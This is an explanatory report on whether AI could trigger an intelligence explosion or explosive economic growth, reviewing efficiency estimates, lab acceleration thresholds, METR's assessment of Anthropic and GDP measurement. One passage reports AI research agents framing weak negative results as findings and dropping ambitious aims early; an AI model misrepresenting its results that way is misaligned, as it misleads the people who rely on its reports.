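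Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slower progress. They trained small models with every combination of public training methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better models raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than leading models use.

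In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how scale-dependent algorithms can lead people to overestimate the progress that software alone would bring. Suppose a new algorithm makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and four times as efficient in runs 100,000 times larger. A laboratory that discovers it while its runs are small and then scales up will record a fourfold gain, but it would have gained only 10% if its number of chips had stayed the same.

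Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice. A laboratory would normally estimate how much computing power last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. Those methods already include earlier discoveries, so any extra benefit these gain from larger training runs isn't counted as new progress. The comparison overstates only the gain from the latest algorithms, and only because computing power has grown since the last comparison. In Davidson's example, a company that triples its computing power in a year measures a gain of about 3.3-fold, compared with 2.5-fold at the old scale. More frequent comparisons would shrink the difference, and Davidson guesses that companies make them every few months.

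That is a good reply to anyone who would discard most of the measured progress. But with an efficiency return of 1.07, even a modest correction could reverse the result. A correction from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, and the same proportional cut would reduce the return from 1.07 to 0.81.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

Kaplan, who works at an AI laboratory, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong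 post, that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post notes that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Errors in such figures can distort outside estimates of efficiency growth. Suppose analysts correctly estimate the computing power of one year's model but overestimate the next year's threefold. If they find that efficiency tripled, it actually rose ninefold. If they had overestimated both models threefold, the errors would cancel and the growth rate would be right. Kaplan's correction therefore raises estimates of efficiency growth only to the extent that the overestimates have grown.

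The disclosure has a clearer effect on coverage. If software accounts for most of the growth in capabilities, Tadepalli's figure of 46% is too low, at least for Anthropic. At 71%, the top of Tadepalli's range, the coverage return would be 5.3. But that return was already well above 1. Also, training a better model with less computing power does not necessarily make it cheaper to run.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further than Kaplan. McCandlish said that progress might speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This statement is a forecast that the feedback will strengthen and doesn't measure the feedback itself.

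### Chips for experiments as a separate limit

Researchers also need chips for experiments. Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

This limit matters less the more easily extra thinking can replace experiments. AI researchers might, for example, choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research computing and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their estimate uses the large fall in the price of computing relative to researchers' wages. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing should lead a laboratory to use 2% more computing per employee.

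They estimated two versions. In the first, all research computing counts equally, and the elasticity is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour replaces computing easily. The second counts only the number of experiments near the size of the leading models. Each of these has become more expensive, because training runs have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. The elasticity is then −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

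If the elasticity is above 1, the outcome depends on the return to research, as in Eth and Davidson's test. If it is below 1, an explosion with fixed chips requires past discoveries to make further progress easier. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They argue that if the first version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result. That would support the second version if they had separate data on research computing. But they had only a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Training computing therefore appears on both sides of the equation in the second version and cancels out. The remaining equation estimates how staff numbers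 responded to prices, after allowing for the size of training runs, and contains no independent information about experiments.

The ratio is also in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the first version if it were constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

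The first version also has weaknesses. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the estimated elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), which is below the dividing line of 1 but not statistically distinguishable from it. The data set has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

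The elasticity makes a large difference. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much research labour but no more chips for experiments. Research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58 and the two inputs have equal weights, but it doesn't rise at all if the elasticity is zero. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a middle case, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, an elasticity of exactly 1. In that case, 100 times the labour gives about 13 times the progress. If Jones's model uses this formula and chips stay fixed, the return to research would need to exceed about 1.8 for an explosion. Only the tenfold and 13-fold estimates of efficiency growth reach that level.

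Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies Greenblatt's formula to Anthropic and attributes less than half of the recent acceleration in the company's research to AI. METR's estimate was 80%. Tadepalli's is lower because it separately counts the effect of additional chips for experiments, which also speed up research. A company has good reason to buy more of these chips when its researchers become more productive.

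## Evidence from AI laboratories that AI speeds up AI research

The strength of the feedback depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the companies doing that research hold most of the relevant records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each included an acceleration threshold in a safety framework, a document listing the capabilities that would require the company to take extra precautions. Such a threshold can serve as a public test only if outsiders can tell when a company has crossed it.

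### Thresholds fixed in advance

Anthropic's threshold is unusually specific. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company crosses it when it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models improve, compared with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

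In August 2026, outsiders could not tell from public information how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's public Risk Report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When Anthropic filed to go public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.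 Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met it.

Even insiders could disagree about whether the threshold has been met, because the answer depends on the baseline. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months. But the threshold's baseline is the fastest sustained pace, not the average. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% above that 19-month average without much help from AI, the ratio would be 1.6.

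OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a numerical threshold. Its highest level of concern applies if AI outperforms human research scientists, or if, for several months in a row, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. Outsiders can see release dates, but OpenAI decides what counts as a generation and may use a model internally long before releasing it. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to a substantial acceleration over historical rates without giving a number, so only the company can say when it has happened.

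METR (2025) defined a threefold acceleration more exactly in its forecasting survey, where experts gave it a median chance of 20% and superforecasters 8%. It asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require growth of a thousandfold a year. Chip purchases count towards the total, so the industry could in principle cross this threshold without any help from AI.

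Outsiders would struggle to check this one too, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. METR's definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to decide when two models are equally capable. The survey was a small pilot, with eight experts and ten superforecasters.

Its most useful result may be what the forecasters said would change their minds. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, but the experts' only from 20% to 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat people at day-long research problems, because many of them already expected this by 2027.

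### Why faster work is not equally faster progress

Suppose AI makes 70% of a research team's work go four times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. A project that took 100 days would then take 47.5 days, with 17.5 for the faster work and 30 for the rest, so it would go 2.1 times as fast. Even if the faster work took no time, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast.

This calculation assumes that the team does the same mix of tasks as before, but in practice researchers do more of whatever has become quicker to do. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Some of the extra experiments will produce useful results, a benefit the calculation leaves out, but each one also needs chips.

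Cotra estimates how much researchers' labour has increased by working backwards in two steps from METR's conclusion that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. First, progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress and its contribution has not sped up, algorithms must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Second, better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not increased, labour must have risen by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates that labour has risen about four- to ninefold.

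Cotra then raises the estimate to roughly tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This would be like every researcher having ten days for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would get in each other's way.

The argument helps show how much more productive individual researchers must become for progress to double. It isn't separate evidence that they have become ten times as productive, because it assumes that progress doubled and that AI caused this. If Anthropic also ran many more experiments, the required productivity gain would be smaller.

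### Trials with software developers

A randomized trial is the cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up work, because chance decides which tasks people do with AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR found that they took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, though the developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

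That result is now out of date. METR (2026) repeated the exercise with newer tools and found signs of a material speed-up, but the method no longer worked properly. Many developers ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on a single task no longer measured their productivity. Some refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

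Neither trial took place in an AI laboratory. Open-source developers don't wait for training runs or choose research directions, and they have no access to unreleased models. But the gap between what the first group believed and what METR measured is a good reason to distrust surveys of laboratory staff.

### What staff report about themselves

Anthropic staff have reported rapidly growing speed-ups from AI. According to a forum thread started by wunan, heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of twofold and a mean above threefold in a system card, the report a company publishes with a new model. A later survey produced the fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the feedback. By October 2026, staff estimated the average speed-up from their best internal model at about 12-fold.

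The first of these numbers came from heavy users and the last from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, so the numbers do not form a single series. According to Brinsa, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR had already criticized an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

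It is also unclear whether people who report being 12 times as fast mean all of their work or only the 70% that AI can help with. If they mean the 70%, their whole job goes 2.8 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithms then improve 1.7 times as fast, and if algorithms supply half of all progress, models improve 1.3 times as fast. If people mean all of their work, the same assumptions imply that models improve 2.2 times as fast. The same poll result can therefore fall on either side of Anthropic's threshold, even before allowing for exaggeration.

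### Merged code and computing budgets

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The count comes from company records, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it measures only one part of research.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies a large uplift. If each line is as good and as concise as before, the uplift from coding agents alone is more than twofold in standard economic models. For example, suppose coding accounts for a third of research effort and researchers divide their time as they used to. In a standard production function, eight times as much code then yields 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research.

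The assumption about quality is doubtful, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the uplift in this example is 1.6. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 finding that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Anthropic's count includes only code that the company accepted, which makes it better evidence than a test score, but a company can lower its standards when code becomes easier to produce.

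OpenAI's best-known figure is a 100-fold rise in six months in the share of its research computing that runs coding models. This measures use of the models, which shows that researchers found them worth running or that managers encouraged their use, but not how much they helped the research. The rise is also hard to interpret without the starting share, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% of the budget and a rise from 0.5% to 50% are both 100-fold.

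### The public record of discoveries

If AI were making research much faster, the results should eventually appear in public. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, collects records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. It looks for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026, including discoveries that no one credited to AI.

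The change was sharpest in security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. The data-transfer tool cURL disclosed nine in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by 10%.

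In mathematics, researchers were clearly writing more. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main online preprint archive roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743. Important results were harder to count, though AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. Cunningham and Rush call this weak evidence of acceleration.

The third category, algorithms, is the closest to AI research. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven algorithm series, five of which are in the following table.

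| Series | Pace of improvement | AI's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (NanoGPT) | About 700-fold faster between 2019 and 2026 | Five contributions, a fairly small share of the total |
| Training an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Latest accepted record about 23% faster than the one before | Set the latest record |
| Chess program (Stockfish) | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One change, which made the program 0.6% faster |
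| Commercial optimization software (Gurobi) | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 | None credited |
| Theoretical limit on the cost of multiplying matrices | Six tiny improvements since 2010 | None |

Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, because AI systems had set records on several optimization problems at trivial cost. They suggest that people may have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities than for improving algorithms. AI may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others, or changes may be easier to see in the better-documented fields.

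Secrecy could also explain the finding, which limits what can be inferred from it about laboratories. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret. Some companies have also restricted how far their public models will help with AI research, so outsiders work with weaker tools than staff do. The public record is therefore evidence against a general acceleration in algorithmic progress up to August, but only weak evidence against an acceleration inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

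### Agents on open research questions

Most tests of AI as a researcher set a fixed goal, such as a lower error rate, and let a computer score the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on something closer to a real research project. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own paper on each question, with six days, $3,000 for running models and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

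The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

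During revision, the agents had to submit their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agent's self-review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. So at least some of the failure came from how the agents responded to known problems, rather than from failing to notice them.

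The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Neither bias seems likely to explain such low scores. A poor choice of software around the model could have lowered the scores, but a repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding software went wrong in almost all the same ways. The bigger limitation is that both companies have since released stronger models.

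The evaluation also tests only whether AI can take over a whole project, which is a narrower question than whether AI speeds up research. A researcher who chooses the question, rejects bad experiments and leaves the engineering to an agent might still work several times as fast. The two papers are mainly evidence against the idea that AI could already replace that researcher. They are also the closest thing so far to the month-long projects that the superforecasters said would change their minds, and the agents failed.

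METR's November 2026 tests of public models support the same conclusion. The models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic combines more kinds of evidence than any of these studies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the process. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

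Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate of 1.9 from benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) supports this, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, including different ones about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

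The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, they exaggerate the later rise, and the acceleration is partly an illusion.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. On the simplest reading of that figure, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, progress without AI would have been more than 1.5 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff also disagreed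 about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

The assessment describes AI that helps people, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers reported "signs of life". This finding is consistent with the shadow evaluations, even though Anthropic's staff had stronger models than Kirgis and colleagues did.

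### A single jump or a lasting change

One of sceptics' two main reasons to doubt the doubling is that benchmark trends may not carry over to real work. Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew more slowly than METR's data implied, which supports this view. If models improve mostly on tasks that resemble tests, scores could accelerate while research inside the company barely speeds up.

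The other reason is that public data may show one jump instead of a faster trend. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models on its internal capability index. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the model arrived about five months ahead of the trend. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the line. Mythos Preview may have scored higher because it was a bigger model than its predecessors, in which case the gain would not repeat.

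The best reply to this second objection uses evidence from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump, but points out that these newer models continue the faster trend. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also thinks they make a lasting change more plausible.

Naam's objection is harder to answer, because the unreleased models' scores are benchmark scores too. METR also saw other evidence, including internal training metrics, and based its judgment partly on that. Naam's figures come from a different company, and METR's most relevant evidence is not public, so the objection remains unresolved.

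### Which evidence is weakest

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has had. Several of these metrics correspond to the evidence from laboratories, which makes that evidence easier to compare.

Staff polls fare worst in this comparison. Chan and colleagues include surveys because surveys are cheap and can be used to compare teams, but they regard self-reports as less objective than experiments. Anthropic's emoji votes also lack the fixed questions and regular schedule of a proper survey. The 14 metrics do not include counts of merged code. OpenAI's computing figure falls under a metric that tracks how a company divides its chips between activities. A shift towards running AI internally is a sign of automation, but it does not show what the automation has achieved.

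Benchmarks can show that automation is getting closer, but may not show how far away it is. Randomized comparisons of people working with and without AI are more convincing, but they are expensive, and their results depend on the participants and tasks. A company could run such a trial on its own researchers, which would avoid the main weakness of METR's trials with open-source developers.

Gains in computing efficiency are the list's most direct measure of progress. Chan and colleagues would expect large, sustained gains in the efficiency of training or running models if AI were speeding up the discovery of better algorithms. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but the company redacted them along with other evidence.

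Chan and colleagues also suggest using software to record how researchers spend their time. The records would show how much of the researchers' work AI can speed up, which is unclear from surveys of personal productivity. The obstacles are mostly practical, such as building the software and protecting employees' privacy.

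## What growth rate, for how long, counts as explosive

The economic claim is about output, which statistical offices already measure, so a test can start from official figures. But authors set different thresholds for explosive growth, and output can grow by 30% in a year for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The thresholds authors have set

Nordhaus says a singularity begins when economic growth passes 20% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold at 30% a year for gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That threshold is about ten times the present rate. Cotra had earlier used 20–30% and required that AI drive the growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also chose 30%, but they require world output in a year to exceed 130% of the highest level in any earlier year.

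At the 20% and 30% thresholds, an economy doubles in 3.8 and 2.6 years respectively, compared with about 23 years at the present 3%. After ten years, it would be about 6 times its starting size at 20% growth and about 14 times at 30%.

Both thresholds are far above what most forecasters expect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff and three other groups, the median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. Some of the economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain even double-digit growth, which has no precedent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Growth of 10% a year would still be too slow to pass any of these tests.

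Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on doubling times, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). Under this test, AI's takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff comes close to Nordhaus's threshold. The test measures how abruptly growth accelerates, and it doesn't classify a takeoff in which output never doubles within a year.

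Christiano gave an example in a reply to the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do, and total output has already doubled over the previous four years. But if AI output grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people, so there would be little warning in the output figures.

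### Guyana and other false positives

Guyana, a country of 0.8 million people, began producing oil in 2019. The growth rates below, in percent, come from the World Bank's *Guyana* data sheet (first two rows) and its April 2026 outlook (third row).

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 43.5 | 20.1 | 63.3 | 33.8 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| Output per person | 43.5 | 18.9 | 62.1 | 33.0 | 43.0 | 14.8 |
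| Output outside oil | – | – | – | 12.3 | 13.8 | 14.3 |

One country's total output grew by more than 20% in five consecutive years and rose 5.4-fold. This would have counted as an explosion under a test that any single country could meet. Output per person narrowly fails the same test, because it grew by only 18.9% in 2021. The choice between total output and output per person usually matters less, since population growth adds only about a percentage point to world growth.

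Using world output excludes Guyana, but it also delays the point at which a large country's growth counts as explosive. If a country that produces a quarter of world output starts growing by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 2%, world growth is only 9% in the first year and takes about seven years to reach 20%.

Rebounds are another source of false positives. If a war halves a country's output and the country recovers in two years, it grows by 41% a year without producing more than it did before the war. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis reported growth at an annual rate of more than 30% for the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic closures. Output had risen by less than 8% in the quarter and was still below its earlier peak. Measuring growth over a longer period doesn't rule out rebounds. AI Impacts found that world output doubled in the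 300 years after 1300, but it had fallen over the previous two centuries. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's rule, growth during a recovery doesn't count until output is well above its old peak.

However, their rule requires only one year of such growth, and one of their arguments for explosive growth is that rapid automation could cause a large but possibly temporary surge. A single year at 30% raises output about as much as nine years at 3%. A one-year surge should count if the claim is about a jump in output, but not if it is about a lasting change in the growth rate.

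A threshold also doesn't show whether growth is still accelerating. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes a case in which machines can do all the work but the supply of land is fixed. If land earns 5% of income, automation raises the steady growth rate more than tenfold, and the rate then stops rising. Most definitions would count this as explosive growth, although it isn't a finite-time singularity.

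### Using AI and building data centres

The claim is about growth after firms have integrated AI into production, so AI must be in wide use and that use must cause the growth. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction (apart from imported parts), even if nobody ever finds a good use for it.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that the computing power used for AI in the United States had a rental value of $37 billion in 2023 and $219 billion in 2025. But they find that official statistics mostly show investment in data centres, while the effects of using AI remain "nearly invisible".

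Growth accounting could start by splitting growth by industry. Suppose the industries that build data centres, chips and power plants produce 10% of output and grow by 130% in a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 10%. Those industries contribute 13 percentage points of growth and the rest contributes 9, so the whole economy grows by 22%. That passes Nordhaus's 20% threshold, although nine-tenths of the economy is growing at half the threshold rate.

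The next stage splits the 10% growth in the rest of the economy by input. If AI equipment and software earn 5% of income there and their quantity doubles, they contribute about 5 percentage points. If labour and other capital contribute 2 points, the remaining 3 are growth in total factor productivity. AI's contribution is then probably between 5 and 8 points, depending on how much of the productivity growth it caused. Comparing industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't would help narrow the range. Many firms rent AI instead of owning it, so statisticians would also have to count purchased AI services as an input.

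Guyana's growth can be split in this way, but only incompletely. Oil output rose by nearly 58% in 2024 (IMF, 2025), which implies that oil contributed roughly 39 of that year's 44 percentage points of growth. But public investment, partly funded by oil revenue, supported much of the growth outside oil. A data-centre boom could likewise raise spending in industries that do not use AI.

Excluding all construction would also be a mistake. In Trammell and Korinek's models, growth accelerates because machines build more machines. If AI-controlled robots built the data centres, that construction would itself be production with AI.

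### How the index can hide an explosion

Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that this makes GDP a poor guide to technological change, because a good that becomes very cheap can lose its weight in the average just as its quantity is growing very fast.

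Suppose people spend half their money on software and half on everything else. The quantity of software doubles every year, while the quantity of everything else grows by 2%. People have limited use for more software, so its price falls by three-quarters a year relative to other prices. The table compares growth calculated at the first year's prices throughout with growth calculated by chain-weighting, the formula US statisticians use, which updates the prices every year.

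| Year | Software's share of spending at the start | Growth with updated prices | Growth at the first year's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 23.0% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 19% | 14.1% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 11% | 8.5% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 5.4% | 93.8% |

Growth in the same economy slows towards 2% by one method and accelerates towards 100% by the other, and neither figure is a mistake. The US moved to chain-weighting in the 1990s partly because computer prices were falling so fast that measured growth depended on an arbitrary choice of base year, according to an official article quoted in comments on *What do GDP growth curves really mean*. Trammell also rejects fixed prices. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, a fixed-price index would record an enormous boom even though the economy had hardly changed.

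In the past this effect has been small. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012, and found that those with the fastest price declines tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed total consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology's share rose as its prices fell, unlike software's share in the example.

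Trammell expects new kinds of goods to make the problem much worse. In one of his examples, the supply of food grows by 5% a year until someone invents the string quartet, the supply of which grows by only 1% a year. As people shift their spending to music, GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though they have music and just as much food as they would have had without it. AI could have the same effect on a large scale if it invents new products faster than it makes each of them abundant. Partly for this reason, Trammell thinks there is about a 50% chance that GDP growth never rises above ten times its present rate.

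### Free services, new products and quality

GDP also leaves out most of the value of free services. Using a free chatbot, for example, adds nothing to recorded sales. New products cause a similar problem because they have no earlier price for comparison. Brynjolfsson (2025) points out that smartphones replaced cameras, recorders and maps, and people then bought fewer of those. In *GDP-B*, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) propose a supplementary measure that adds the missing value. They estimate it through experiments in which people choose between keeping a service, such as Facebook, and receiving money to give it up.

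Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains hedonic adjustment, the method statisticians use for existing products. They treat a product as a bundle of characteristics and compare prices with those characteristics held constant. The corrections can be large over a long period. A study described in City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* found that US consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold in existing figures. But that difference is only about 1.5 percentage points a year, and an error would have to be more than ten times as large to hide growth of 20% a year.

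Korinek and McKelvey's figures suggest that AI is not yet causing explosive growth that GDP fails to measure. They estimate that US AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Most of this output is an input to other production, so GDP doesn't count it separately. If all the quality gains had passed directly into final output, they would have added at most 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, and total growth would still have been well below 10%.

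Quality adjustment can also exaggerate growth. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output falls by 94% a year, based on the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. If households always spent 1% of their budget on AI and statisticians used that estimate, AI would add about 8 percentage points a year to real consumption growth with yearly price comparisons, and about 3 with quarterly ones. People might notice little difference in their lives, because higher benchmark scores don't always make a product more useful. GDP would also overstate the change if people started paying AI services to do what they had done themselves, since it excludes unpaid work at home.

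### A fully specified threshold

The following test is an illustration, and its numbers are open to argument. Explosive growth from AI has occurred if all of these conditions hold:

- **Growth:** in each of five consecutive years, chain-weighted real world output is at least 20% above its highest level in any earlier year.
- **Use:** when the five years begin, firms that produce at least half of world output regularly use AI in their main work.
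- **Breadth:** industries other than AI chips, data centres and their power supply grow by at least 10% a year on average.
- **Cause:** growth accounting attributes at least half of the growth to AI equipment, AI services and any rise in productivity growth above its average over the previous 20 years.

The claim fails if no such period begins within 15 years of AI reaching the required level of use.

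World output would have to rise 2.5-fold in five years, so neither an oil discovery in a small country nor an ordinary recovery could meet the test. At Davidson's 30%, it would have to rise 3.7-fold. Someone who cares about the size of the change could object to the five-year rule, because three years of 50% annual growth would raise output 3.4-fold and still fail. An economy in which robots mainly build more robots could wrongly fail the breadth condition. Under the condition on cause, productivity gains are attributed to AI even though they may have other causes. The choice of exchange rates also affects how much each country counts towards world output.

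Trammell's objection is harder to meet, because choosing a different growth rate or duration doesn't help. An economy that used AI mostly to invent new goods could transform people's lives without ever reaching 20% growth. Testers could also track energy use, which doesn't depend on how people divide their spending, but this measure would miss growth that came from using energy more efficiently.

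## How AI in production could make economic growth explode

Machines have improved for two centuries, yet output per person in rich countries grows by only about 2% a year. The usual explanation is that machines need people to work alongside them, and the number of people grows slowly. Economists have modelled several ways AI could remove that limit, each of which depends on conditions that data can help check.

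### Capital that replaces labour easily

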